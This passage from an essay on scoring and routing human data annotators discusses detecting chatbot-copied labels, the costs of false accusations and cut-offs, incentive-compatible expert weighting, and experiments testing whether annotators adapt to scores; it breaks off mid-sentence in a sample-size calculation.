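In their worst trials, the older methods ranked cheaters above genuine annotators more often than not. They worked well when few annotators copied, because a few copiers stand out, and got worse as copying spread. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the conditioned method beat ordinary correlated agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02, so its large advantage comes from one preference dataset.

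The simulated copiers were also easier to catch than many real ones would be. They copied every answer, never edited one, and in the main test used the same model as the requester. The five models in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are much weaker than the models annotators can use now. Newer models might match human choices more closely, leaving less human agreement for the method to detect. Researchers would need to repeat the test with current models and with real people they had asked to copy.

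An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people on the score alone. Suppose the scores of honest annotators and cheaters follow bell curves of the same width, and 100 of a company's 1,000 annotators cheat. A cut-off that flags 50 of the cheaters would also flag about 64 honest annotators. The score would be more useful for deciding whose work to examine.

This costs little because the requester needs answers from a chatbot but not from experts. In most tests, the chatbot's answers to half the tasks were enough for the score to outperform ordinary correlated agreement. Using the score as a private check would also give annotators less reason to look for a chatbot the requester doesn't use.

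### Detectors and false accusations

Text detectors can't check a choice between two responses, because it contains no prose. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's optional detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss a copied rating. Detectors can check the written reasons that some projects require, but these are often short, and a rater may have used a chatbot only to correct the grammar of their own reason.

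Requesters often rely on weaker signs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 44 who had seen AI use in their own crowdsourced text, 28 cited a writing style that seemed typical of AI, and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Only five had used detection software. Seventeen had rejected submissions, and 17 had blocked workers.

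Suspected model users took longer than others in Xu and Malkin's survey, so speed is a poor guide. Xu and Malkin also tried counting how often people left the survey page. This measure agreed with their main test for 80 per cent of participants, but it missed many suspected users and flagged many other people. Careful raters should check facts, and they may leave the page to do so.

Two researchers in the same study judged the written answers by eye. They suspected six people whom the main test had cleared, and thought the answers of 11 people it had flagged looked genuine. It isn't clear whether the researchers or the test was right in these cases, because Xu and Malkin had no record of who had used a chatbot. The test can also flag people for innocent reasons, such as writing their answers in another program before pasting them in.

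One of the study's attention checks asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. The difference is large, but a requester who treated such an answer as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse people who chose Turing themselves. The difference may also disappear when newer models give different answers.

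Even a very accurate detector can produce many false accusations when cheating is rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific tool for finding surveys that chatbots completed on their own. It correctly identified all 125 surveys by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 by humans. But with only 124 human surveys tested, its true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent. At that rate, if 1 per cent of 10,000 surveys came from chatbots, the tool would find those 100 and also flag about 240 honest people. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would take a larger test.

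Preventing copying avoids some of these accusations but can spoil the data in other ways. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used AI. They also found that 29 per cent of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Some people who would otherwise have pasted a chatbot's answer seem to have given no real answer instead. The restriction also removed the evidence that the researchers had used to detect copying.

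Politely asking annotators not to use AI may do less harm. Xu and Malkin made this request to 50 Prolific participants, and none triggered their test. Four of the 50 participants who weren't asked did trigger it, though a difference that small could be chance. In the summarising experiment, direct requests reduced AI use but also led to summaries with fewer important keywords. This is a drawback if the requester wants the best summary, but perhaps not if the aim is to learn how people summarise.

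### Allowing help and asking about it

*Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that banning AI from annotation will be futile because detection can't keep up. It recommends that platforms train workers to use AI responsibly and make that use transparent. Workers have long used scripts and other tools, and those who can't use AI may fall behind those who can. Veselovsky and colleagues also warn against treating all use of language models as cheating.

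This case is strong for tasks with a factual answer. A rater who uses a chatbot to find the recommended dose of a medicine, then confirms it in a drug reference, may give a better judgement than one who relies on memory. The case is much weaker when the requester wants to know which response people prefer. The requester could get a model's preference more cheaply by querying the model directly, and would not mistake it for a person's.

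Velutharambath and colleagues found a similar division among the researchers they surveyed. Of the 120 who answered a question on acceptable use, about half said limited help from AI would be fine in some situations, most often for editing or correcting grammar. Twelve per cent said using AI was never acceptable. Others would allow unrestricted use in studies of how people work with AI.

A project that allows help should specify exactly what kinds. For preference data, the rules might permit translation, grammar correction and looking up facts, but prohibit asking a chatbot which response is better. Raters could report on the form which tool they used and for what, since a yes-or-no question about AI use wouldn't distinguish a rater who corrected a comma from one who copied the whole answer.

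Raters will admit to using AI only if admitting it doesn't count against them. In the summarising experiment, 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. If declaring help lowers a rater's score or leads to extra audits, honest raters will lose work to those who keep quiet. A requester should make sure that declaring permitted help doesn't affect the reliability score, and should record the help with the answer so that anyone using the data can check whether assisted judgements differ from unaided ones.

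The form can also record the rater's own choice before they consult anything, then let them change it. In the medicine example, a rater might first pick the fluent response, then look up the dose and switch to the other. The requester would keep both answers and the reason for the change. A rater could still consult a chatbot before entering the first answer, but would gain little by hiding help that the project allows.

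## Turning scores into assignments

A requester with a reliability score for each annotator still has to decide how to use it. The requester can remove everyone below a cut-off, give high scorers more work or earlier access to it, count their answers more heavily, or send people the kinds of task they do best. Annotators respond to these consequences as well as to how the score is calculated, so the same score can lead to different behaviour under different rules.

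### Removing people below a cut-off

A test that seems fair can remove many good annotators if the requester keeps repeating it. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of failing a test that requires at least 8 correct answers to 10 gold questions. The chance of passing ten such tests in a row is 0.93¹⁰, or 48 per cent, so if one failure removes an annotator, about half of these annotators are gone after ten tests. The same ten tests remove 11 per cent of annotators who are right 95 per cent of the time.

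These losses occur because the requester ignores an annotator's earlier results each time. Other rules use the same 100 gold questions with far fewer mistakes:

| When the requester removes someone | Share of 90%-accurate annotators removed | Share of 70%-accurate annotators removed | Average gold questions a 70%-accurate annotator answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any failed test of ten | 52% | over 99% | 16 |
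| After two failed tests in a row | 4% | 96% | 42 |
| After scoring below 80% on all 100 | under 0.1% | 98% | 100 |

Waiting for all 100 answers protects good annotators best, but it lets weak ones stay much longer. Removing access after two failures in a row is a reasonable compromise. But someone who has just passed a test knows they can fail the next one and keep their access, so they may relax until they fail one.

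Cut-offs also make difficult tasks risky. Suppose an annotator is right on 95 per cent of easy tasks and 70 per cent of hard ones. If the requester checks a tenth of tasks and each mismatch costs $8.70 in expected future work, as in the earlier example, a hard task costs the annotator

0.10 × 0.25 × $8.70 ≈ $0.22

more than an easy one, before counting the extra time. If both pay $2.50, the annotator has a reason to skip the hard one. The reason is much stronger for someone just above the cut-off, who could lose everything with one more mistake.

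*Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) tested for similar caution. The researchers gave 40 Mechanical Turk workers 15 minutes to earn as much as possible from a list of more than fifty tasks, with a bonus only for accepted work. Beside each task, workers saw how often the requester supposedly rejected work, which the researchers had assigned at random. Of the 180 tasks the workers completed, 75 per cent came from requesters with listed rejection rates of 3 per cent or less, 11 per cent from those with rates of 10 to 20 per cent, and 14 per cent from those with rates of 40 to 60 per cent.

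The workers were avoiding unpaid work, not protecting a long-term score, and the tasks with high rejection rates were no harder than the others. But in ordinary annotation, harder tasks usually carry a greater risk of a bad mark, so people avoiding that risk will tend to avoid them. A requester can counter this by paying more for hard tasks, or by comparing each annotator only with others who did the same tasks.

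### Honest annotators with low scores

Someone with a score of 70 per cent may be careless, less skilled, or unlucky in the tasks they received. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much the tasks matter. The researchers analysed about a million answers from 94 annotators to simple questions about street images, such as whether the object in a box was a human being, and modelled which answers would differ from the majority's. Knowing the image improved the model's predictions more than knowing the annotator did by one measure, and slightly less by another.

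In the fitted model, the risk of a minority answer also varied with time, reaching its lowest point after about an hour and a half of continuous work and then rising. In a smaller dataset with 18 annotators, no clear effect of time remained once the model accounted for the image and the annotator. A requester who ranked people by their raw agreement could therefore penalise them for difficult images, and perhaps for long shifts.

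Removing honest but less skilled annotators also wastes evidence. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time makes their answer nine times as likely as the alternative. A vote from someone who is right 70 per cent of the time makes it 2.3 times as likely. If three such people agree, and they make their mistakes independently, their answer is almost 13 times as likely, which is stronger evidence than the more accurate annotator's single vote and may cost less.

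Liao and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2017 method by Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, which filters out annotators who repeatedly disagree with others. Filtering makes sense when annotators are trying to damage the data. But the only annotator who understands a regional dialect may also disagree repeatedly, so a requester should have someone read a sample of the disputed answers before removing anyone. Even if the answers turn out to be wrong, offering easier tasks or a way back through training, like Unbabel's, may be better than removing the annotator permanently.

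### Rationing work gradually

A requester can avoid the sudden loss of access by varying the amount of work with the score. If it offered hours in proportion to an annotator's score on ten gold questions, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would typically get about a tenth more or less work than their average. They would no longer have a 7 per cent chance of losing all their work after each test.

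But when scores measure agreement, gradual rationing lowers a rater's pay for every dissent. With a cut-off of 80 per cent agreement, a rater who agrees with colleagues 95 per cent of the time has room to dissent when they think the majority is wrong. If each percentage point of agreement is instead worth 1 per cent of their hours, a rater on $435 a week who gives an honest minority answer on the one task in five that resembles the medicine example would lose about 4 points of agreement, or $17 a week. Because gradual rationing extends the pressure to follow the majority to raters who would otherwise feel secure, it is better suited to scores from gold questions than to agreement scores.

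Requesters can also ration work by giving some people earlier access. Gaikwad and colleagues built a system called Boomerang that does this on the crowdsourcing platform Daemo. A new project goes first to workers whom the requester has rated highly. When these workers' completion rate falls to a set fraction of its peak, such as 30 per cent, the system opens the project to the next group. New workers start just below the middle rating so that a few early bad marks don't shut them out. Recent ratings count more than old ones so that workers can recover from low ratings.

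If there is plenty of work, people with lower ratings only wait a little longer. When work is scarce, the top group may finish everything and leave nothing for everyone else. Early access could also add to the rush that the former Outlier worker Clara described, because each group would have to finish as much as it could before the next one arrived. Reserving some tasks for each group would reduce both problems.

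### Giving some answers more weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study what happens when people care about the weight an algorithm gives their predictions. In each round, every expert privately believes that an event has some probability *b*, and reports a probability *p*, which may be different. The algorithm combines the reports into its own prediction. It then learns whether the event happened (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0) and updates each expert's weight:

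new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss).

Here η sets how harshly the algorithm punishes mistakes. The choice of loss determines whether honesty pays. Absolute loss is the distance between the report and the outcome, |*p* − *r*|, and quadratic loss is the square of that distance. For an expert who believes the probability is 0.49, the expected losses are:

| Report | Absolute loss | Quadratic loss |
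|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (honest) | 0.4998 | 0.2499 |
| 0 | 0.4900 | 0.4900 |

Under absolute loss, an expert who believes an event has a 0.49 probability does best to report 0, and one who believes 0.51 does best to report 1. Under quadratic loss, experts always do best to report what they believe. Exaggeration can change the combined answer. If the first expert has an equally weighted colleague who is certain that the event will happen, their beliefs average about 0.75, but under absolute loss they report 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, a tie.

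Many annotation forms lose the same information because they only let raters choose between two responses. A rater who is 51 per cent sure gives the same answer as one who is 99 per cent sure. A requester could ask for a probability instead, but should then score it with quadratic loss or another rule that rewards honesty.

The usual way to judge such an algorithm is by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best single expert:

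regret = algorithm's total loss − total loss of the best expert, chosen in hindsight.

Regret "vanishes" if the average regret per prediction shrinks towards zero over time. Roughgarden and Schrijvers measure the best expert's loss by what that expert believed, not by what they reported. Standard randomised algorithms have vanishing regret when experts are honest. But if experts are self-interested and the requester cares about absolute loss, no natural algorithm does, whether or not it makes honesty the best choice. The paper's best guarantee for a method that makes honesty the best choice is an expected loss of at most about 2.62 times the best expert's.

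The algorithm has to set weights by a different measure from the one the requester cares about. Suppose a cautious expert always reports 50 per cent, while another makes fully confident predictions that are alternately right and wrong. Their total absolute losses are equal. But if the algorithm uses quadratic loss to keep reports honest, with η at 0.2, the cautious expert has more than three times the other's weight after 20 predictions. If the cautious expert then starts making confident mistakes, the algorithm will still give that expert more weight for some time.

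### When influence is relative

Quadratic loss keeps experts honest only if they care about their own weight and not their weight relative to others'. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that experts usually care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence.

This brings back a reason to exaggerate. Suppose you are one of three experts, and you believe an event has a 50 per cent chance while the other two report that it won't happen. If it does happen, they will lose much of their weight, so any weight you keep will be a larger share of the total. Your best report is therefore slightly higher than your belief, at about 52 per cent when η is 0.3. The standard method no longer guarantees honesty, though the distortion is small in this example.

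Freeman and colleagues fix this with a rule that works like a bet:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)).

Experts who do better than the weighted average gain shares from those who do worse, and the shares always add up to one. The rule is incentive compatible under quadratic loss, and its regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*) for *K* experts and *T* predictions. With ten experts, the regret per prediction is at most about 0.1 after 1,000 predictions and 0.01 after 100,000.

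Freeman and colleagues ran this rule and a similar standard one on the same forecasts of American football games, and the two had almost the same regret. Guaranteeing honesty therefore made little difference to accuracy in that comparison. But the forecasts had already been made, so the test couldn't show whether people would have answered differently under the new rule.

The guarantee covers only experts who think one round ahead, but annotators may care about months of work. Freeman and colleagues found examples in which experts who planned further ahead could gain by lying, though the gains were negligible. They also offer a rule that gives such experts no reason to lie. After each event, the rule runs a lottery in which more accurate experts have better odds, then follows whoever has won most often. It did worse on the football data, and there is no proof that its regret vanishes.

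All these rules need a report from every expert in every round, but a requester who sends each task to only one annotator never sees how the others would have answered. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) illustrates this case with an agency that hires one forecaster at a time for a fixed fee. The forecaster's incentive is the chance of being hired again, which is close to an annotator's situation.

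For this case, Freeman and colleagues adapted their rule to choose experts mostly according to their shares but occasionally at random. They proved that its regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for the best methods that assume honest experts. Over a million tasks, ignoring constants, those bounds are 10,000 and 1,000. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that this rule can't do better in the worst case, but they leave open whether a different honest rule could close the gap.

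In practice, the random choices also give people with low scores a chance to show that they have improved, which they can't do if the requester stops sending them work. With ten annotators and 10,000 tasks, the settings in Freeman and colleagues' proof assign about 8 per cent of tasks at random.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that their setting differs from peer prediction because the outcome is eventually revealed, as it is in a football game. When annotators compare two chatbot responses, there is often no outcome that anyone will ever learn.

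Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply quadratic-loss weights to RLHF. Each labeller reports the probability that one response is better than the other. The developer trains the model, releases it, and learns from customers' experience which response was really preferred. It then reduces each labeller's weight in proportion to their average squared error. They prove that honest reporting is best and that regret vanishes under this method, but not when the developer simply averages the reports.

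The proof requires customers to reveal the answer for each comparison, which they can hardly do if they see only one of the two responses. It also assumes that labellers care about their total weight, so Freeman and colleagues' objection about relative influence applies. The simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so they don't show how real labellers would behave. Still, the paper addresses a problem that most of the field has set aside. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a body of RLHF work that assumes truthful feedback without considering labellers' incentives.

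A requester who has no outcome to score against might use other annotators' answers instead. Quadratic loss would then encourage honest forecasts of those answers. In the medicine example, the rater is 70 per cent sure that B is right but expects only 40 per cent of colleagues to choose it. This rater should report 0.7 for B if scored against the truth, but 0.4 if scored against a random colleague. Weights based on consensus, like those in Beskorovainyi's system, therefore have the same weakness as other agreement scores, however carefully the requester chooses the loss.

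Gold questions can supply the missing outcomes if the requester updates weights only on those questions. But the experts in these models form beliefs without effort, whereas a rater has to read two long responses to form one. The weight must therefore also matter enough to the rater to justify that effort.

### Cancelling answers that will probably be outvoted

Liao and colleagues' main proposal is to use an annotator's predicted disagreement with the majority to decide whether to assign them a task. Annotation companies often collect five or more answers to the same question and keep the majority answer. If a company can predict that someone's answer will be in the minority, it can cancel that assignment and save the money.

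Fewer answers can give a better result if they are more accurate. With five independent votes, each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. With three independent votes, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

Liao and colleagues simulated the policy on the street-image answers. The model learned from the first 36 hours of work without cancelling anything, then updated every hour. It never cancelled an assignment if the annotator or the question was new to it, if the question had fewer than three earlier yes-or-no votes, or if more than a fifth of those votes were in the minority. Otherwise, it cancelled assignments with a high predicted risk of disagreement. At its most aggressive setting, it removed 35 per cent of the repeated answers and kept more than 99.9 per cent of the original majority labels. Cancelling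 the same number at random kept fewer labels.

As the share of cancelled work rose from 14 to 35 per cent, all of the cancelled assignments came from the same 68 of the 87 annotators. At 35 per cent, nine annotators had lost more than half their assignments, though none had lost all of them. Liao and colleagues warn platforms to watch for such uneven cuts.

The annotators had finished their work before anyone ran the simulation, so they couldn't respond to the policy. Annotators who knew about it and were paid per answer would have a reason to raise their predicted agreement with the majority, either by learning the task properly or by herding.

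Annotators would also have a reason to hide uncertainty. They could answer "can't solve", but the model counted every such answer as a minority report. In the dataset used for the simulation, about 80 per cent of all answers were "no", so an annotator who couldn't make out an image would do better to guess "no" than to answer "can't solve". In the smaller dataset, "can't solve" apparently accounted for nearly nine in ten minority reports. A requester who wants people to admit uncertainty should leave "can't solve" answers out of the prediction.

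The rule's safeguards may also make it harder for annotators to recover from a poor score. Because the safeguards protect new and disputed questions, an annotator rated as risky keeps those assignments and loses many of the settled ones. That annotator will then disagree with the majority more often, though the model partly corrects for this by estimating how ambiguous each image is.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a minority answer can contain useful information, but they use the majority label as their standard. This is sensible for deciding whether an object is a pedestrian, where most disagreements are probably mistakes. By this standard, a policy that turned every annotator into a follower would look like a complete success, because the remaining answers would always match the majority. The standard would be a poor choice for preference data, where the cancelled answers might be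 the only record that some people disagreed.

### Matching people to tasks

Annotators with the same overall score can have very different strengths. Suppose one annotator is right on 90 per cent of medical questions and 60 per cent of legal ones, while another is right on 60 per cent of medical questions and 90 per cent of legal ones. If each answers equal numbers of both, both score 75 per cent. Giving each annotator only their better subject would raise accuracy to 90 per cent without replacing anyone.

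The requester needs more gold questions to score annotators by subject than to score them overall. For an annotator who is right 80 per cent of the time, an overall score based on 100 gold questions has a typical error of about 4 percentage points. If those questions are split evenly across five subjects, each subject's score is based on only 20 questions and has a typical error of about 9 points. Assignments based on small differences between subject scores would therefore depend largely on luck.

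Matching can also lower a skilled annotator's pay. If medical comparisons take 20 minutes and easier ones take ten, but both pay $2.50, an annotator who is good at medicine will be sent work at $7.50 an hour instead of $15. They would earn more by deliberately missing a few medical gold questions, as long as their other scores stayed high. Paying for the expected time removes this incentive. But if medical work pays much more, people have a reason to exaggerate their expertise or look up the gold answers, so the requester should test them on questions they haven't seen before.

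An annotator who moves to harder tasks will probably make more mistakes. If the requester then compares their overall score with those of people on easy tasks, the annotator could eventually lose their place because they did well in a subject.

### Making ratings matter to the people who give them

Many scores come from human reviewers or requesters, who may not say what they think. Gaikwad and colleagues report that acceptance rates on Mechanical Turk were often above 97 per cent regardless of work quality. Some requesters never rejected anything, to avoid dealing with complaints, and raters tended to round up. When nearly everyone has an excellent score, a requester can't use scores to decide who should get the work.

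Boomerang is designed to correct inflated ratings by making them affect the person who gave them. A requester who rates a poor worker highly will get more work from that worker in the future. Workers also rate requesters, and tasks from the requesters they rated highly appear at the top of their task list.

Gaikwad and colleagues tested this on 35 experienced requesters, who rated the results of three tasks. Half of them used ordinary ratings with no consequences. The others knew that they would get a worker back more often after a high rating and less often after a low one. Afterwards, each requester privately chose the best of three workers, ten times over, and the researchers checked how well the earlier ratings predicted those choices.

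Ordinary ratings predicted an average of 3.9 of the ten choices, barely more than the 3.3 expected from guessing, while Boomerang ratings predicted 4.6. Requesters also became much less generous, with top ratings falling from 15.2 to 8.7 out of 21, but their ratings still failed to predict more than half of their private choices. In a similar test with 42 workers, the number of correctly predicted choices between requesters rose from 4.5 to 5.6.

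In another experiment, 12 requesters accepted or rejected work that the researchers had already marked as correct or incorrect. Half learned that future workers would see how often these requesters rejected work from people with similar ratings. They therefore risked driving away good workers if they rejected too much and attracting careless ones if they accepted everything. Their decisions matched the researchers' 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the other requesters.

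These experiments were small, and no participant had a long-term stake in the platform. Gaikwad and colleagues think this may have weakened the effect, but they acknowledge that novelty may have caused some of it. Boomerang also has little influence on a requester who plans to post only one project.

An annotation company could use the same idea for its reviewers by sending them more work from the raters they marked highly. Reviewers would then have a reason to stop giving everyone top marks. But a reviewer who honestly prefers raters with the same opinions would see more and more of their work, and those raters would get more work by agreeing with the reviewer. Boomerang brings ratings closer to what the reviewer thinks, which helps only as far as the reviewer's judgement is good. The company could limit the influence of one reviewer's taste by assigning only some of the work according to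 marks and the rest at random.

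## Testing whether annotators are adapting to their scores

Suppose a requester starts assigning work by agreement score, and annotators agree with one another more often over the next month. They may be herding, they may be reading more carefully, or the people who disagreed most may have left. A before-and-after comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the rules changed for everyone at once. The requester needs to randomly assign annotators to different rules and have them do the same tasks over the same weeks.

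### Knowing the rule and having something to lose

Annotators will change their answers to suit a score only if they have some idea of what raises it and a reason to care. An experiment can vary these two things separately by dividing annotators into four groups:

| | Score doesn't affect future work | Score affects future work |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule not explained** | Ordinary work, for comparison | Effect of having something to lose while guessing at the rule |
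| **Rule explained** | Effect of knowing the rule with nothing to lose | Combined effect, where adaptation should be strongest |

The requester tells everyone truthfully whether the score will affect their future work. Annotators in the bottom row also read a plain explanation, such as "Your score rises when your answer matches other annotators' answers." Pay, tasks and feedback are the same for everyone. If dissent falls after the explanation even among people whose scores won't affect their future work, they may have taken it as a hint that the requester wants agreement.

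A warehouse experiment shows why the explanation matters. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) studied 1,294 new workers. Some earned bonuses for beating a target speed that the company would later adjust to how fast they had worked, so working fast made future bonuses harder to earn. The researchers' model predicted that workers who understood this would slow down by at least 5.5 per cent, but output fell by only 0.1 per cent, which could be chance. Output had risen by 12.5 per cent when the company first added speed bonuses with fixed targets, so its workers did respond to simpler incentives. In a later online experiment, 19 per cent of workers mentioned the reason to slow down under complex rules and 44 per cent did under simpler ones.

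Annotators who keep answering honestly when the scoring rule is obscure may not have worked out what raises their score. In that case, their honesty wouldn't show how they would behave once somebody posted the rule on a forum. At the end of the experiment, the requester should ask everyone what they thought raised their score, partly to find out whether the explanation had spread to the other groups.

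The requester should also delay the consequences. If low scorers lose work during the experiment, the annotators who remain will look different even if nobody has changed an answer. The requester could give everyone the same amount of work for four weeks, then use the scores to choose who is offered extra work the following month. That way, no one loses income they already had. Some people will still quit, so the requester should report how many left each group and how they had been answering.

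### Measuring quality outside the score

To judge the experiment, the requester needs hidden checks, which look like ordinary tasks but never count towards the score. If the requester used the scores instead, any trick that raised a score would look like better work. Annotators know that some of their answers count towards the score, but not which ones, and they never see the results of the hidden checks.

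Gaikwad and colleagues took a similar precaution in the Boomerang experiments on reputation scores. They compared people's ratings with private choices that had no consequences, then tested whether those choices were comparable between groups. Neutral raters who didn't know which group each choice came from agreed with 62 per cent of the choices in one group and 65 per cent in the other.

Some hidden checks should have a correct answer that most people miss, like the medicine comparison in which the fluent response gives the wrong dose. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators who don't risk losing work pick the wrong response. That share should fall, perhaps to 50 per cent, if a score makes people more careful, and rise if it makes them herd. On ordinary comparisons, where the majority is usually right, care and herding both reduce dissent, so the requester can't tell them apart.

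Dissent also needs to be measured against a fixed standard, and each group's own majority can shift as its members change their answers. It would be better for the requester to have a separate panel with nothing at stake answer the same comparisons beforehand, then count how often each annotator disagrees with that panel's majority.

### Four signs and their innocent explanations

| Behaviour | What the requester would see | What else could cause it |
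|---|---|---|
| Herding | Dissent falls when the requester scores agreement | Annotators read more carefully or learn the guidelines |
| Gaming gold questions | Annotators do better on recognisable checks than on hidden ones | The recognisable checks are easier |
| Copying a model | Answers move towards one model's | The model is often right, so careful annotators agree with it |
| Working to a cut-off | Scores bunch just above the cut-off | People below it leave, or the score can take only a few values |

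The random groups help to rule out most of these innocent explanations. Suppose that, on the gold questions, annotators with nothing to lose get 95 per cent of the recognisable checks right and 85 per cent of the hidden ones. That 10-point gap reflects the difference in difficulty. If annotators whose future work is at stake get 97 and 80 per cent right on the same questions, their gap is 17 points, and difficulty can't explain the extra seven.

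Copying from a chatbot is harder to identify, because honest annotators often agree with chatbots. The requester can look at comparisons where an expert has settled the answer and a popular chatbot gets it wrong. Careful annotators will make some of the same mistakes, especially if they and the chatbot both prefer fluent answers, so the requester can measure how much more often annotators make those mistakes when their work is at stake. The requester could also compare the groups on the conditioned score that Zhang and colleagues designed to detect copied answers. Neither measure would show whether an annotator had used a chatbot or had only come to prefer the same answers.

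Scores can bunch just above a cut-off even when annotators aren't adapting to it. If the cut-off is 80 per cent and a test has ten gold questions, the only passing scores are 80, 90 and 100 per cent. An annotator who has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, and doesn't know about the cut-off, will score exactly 80 per cent on about 30 per cent of tests. Better evidence of adaptation would be annotators who do worse on hidden checks when their scores are comfortably above the cut-off and improve when their scores get close to it.

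### A pass mark that people could see

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with a very similar design. The 1,134 workers judged whether short descriptions matched parts of photographs. Each task contained 58 descriptions, including three checks with known answers. The researchers required some workers to score 96 per cent on their last 30 checks and others to score 70 per cent. They rejected work from anyone below the pass mark unless that person got all three checks in the current task right. Some workers could see their score and the pass mark, while others learned only whether their work had been accepted.

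Neither the pass mark nor its visibility significantly affected the average rating, which was between 93 and 95 per cent in all four groups. Workers who knew that 70 per cent was enough didn't relax. But of the 267 who completed tasks under a visible 96 per cent mark, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it. A requester looking only at the people still working would have seen scores bunched above 96 per cent and might have concluded that the strict mark had made workers try harder.

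This is good evidence that people leaving can look like people adapting, but weaker evidence that annotators don't adapt. The researchers measured quality with the same checks that decided whether they accepted the work, and those checks were very easy. One paired the description "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. A worker could have become careless about the difficult descriptions and still passed every check. The score also determined whether workers were paid for the task they had just done, not which tasks they would get next.

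In the same paper, Hata and colleagues analysed months of ordinary work and found that accuracy barely changed. But the writing became slightly more repetitive, and about 7 per cent of the people describing images settled into writing generic sentences that would fit almost any picture. Those sentences were correct, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the change.

### Experiments with pay

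Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. The researchers told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee this payment, and told the other half nothing about what work would be accepted. Within each half, a third of the workers were offered no bonus, a third got an extra dollar whatever they did, and a third got the extra dollar only if they found 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found.

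Among workers without the guarantee, those with the performance bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. The unconditional dollar had the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker, compared with an average of $0.97 for the performance bonus. Among workers with no bonus, the guarantee lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5. People had apparently been working partly to avoid rejection, even though nobody had mentioned a standard.

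Workers' beliefs about the standard mattered too. In a follow-up experiment, some had to find five mistakes to earn the bonus, while others had to find 25 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the second target was at most five. Workers given the percentage still found 1.9 more mistakes on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many there were and aimed high to be safe.

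The bonus had no clear effect on transcribing handwriting or heavily accented speech, where workers who spent longer didn't do noticeably better. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether workers who spend longer do better work. An annotation company could use the same pilot to understand why a score failed to raise accuracy. If reading for longer doesn't improve the answers, the score may still have made people try harder. The pilot wouldn't rule out herding, which takes no extra effort.

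These experiments varied payment for one short task but didn't vary workers' access to future work. The guarantee comes closest to testing that, because a rejection on Mechanical Turk also lowers a worker's approval rating, which other requesters can see. But the guarantee protected both the 50 cents and the rating, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

Four of the fourteen incentive schemes in Shaw, Horton and Chen's 2011 experiment tied pay to performance. These four differed in whether the payment was described as a reward or a penalty, and in whether answers were judged by accuracy or by agreement with other workers. According to Ho and colleagues, the bonus was only three cents on top of 30 cents, and only one of the four schemes, the penalty for disagreement, produced results clearly different from ordinary pay. Workers who were told about the penalty were also subject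 to it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of having money at stake.

### When reviews open up more work

*Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016), an experiment on Daemo, came closer to testing routing. It randomly divided 300 Mechanical Turk workers into two groups for two weeks. Workers in both groups reviewed samples of one another's work without knowing whose it was. In one group, the reviews moved workers up or down a series of levels, and those at higher levels could be paid to review the level below. In the other, the reviews had no consequences.

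Reviews with consequences were less generous, averaging 2.5 out of 4 compared with 3.0 for reviews without consequences. They were also more informative, with a correlation of 0.36 with workers' accuracy on gold questions. The correlation in the other group was 0.18, which could have been chance. Accuracy was somewhat higher in the group with levels, but that difference could also have been chance (p = 0.07).

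One worker complained that reviewers were being harsh "in order to show that they deserve to be in Level 2". If the worker was right, the reviewers were adapting too, by marking people down to protect their own standing. But we would also expect lower marks from honest reviewers who took the job more seriously because it mattered, and the closer match with accuracy favours this second explanation.

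The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because only workers in the group with levels saw their reviewers' comments. Whiting and colleagues found that neither the reported usefulness of feedback nor activity on the forum predicted accuracy, and concluded that the improvement in review accuracy probably came from the levels. A cleaner experiment would send the same comments to both groups and let the levels affect future work in only one.

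### How many people the test needs

Suppose annotators with nothing to lose dissent on 20 per cent of comparisons, and the requester wants to be able to detect a fall to 15 per cent. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. If every judgement were independent, each group would need

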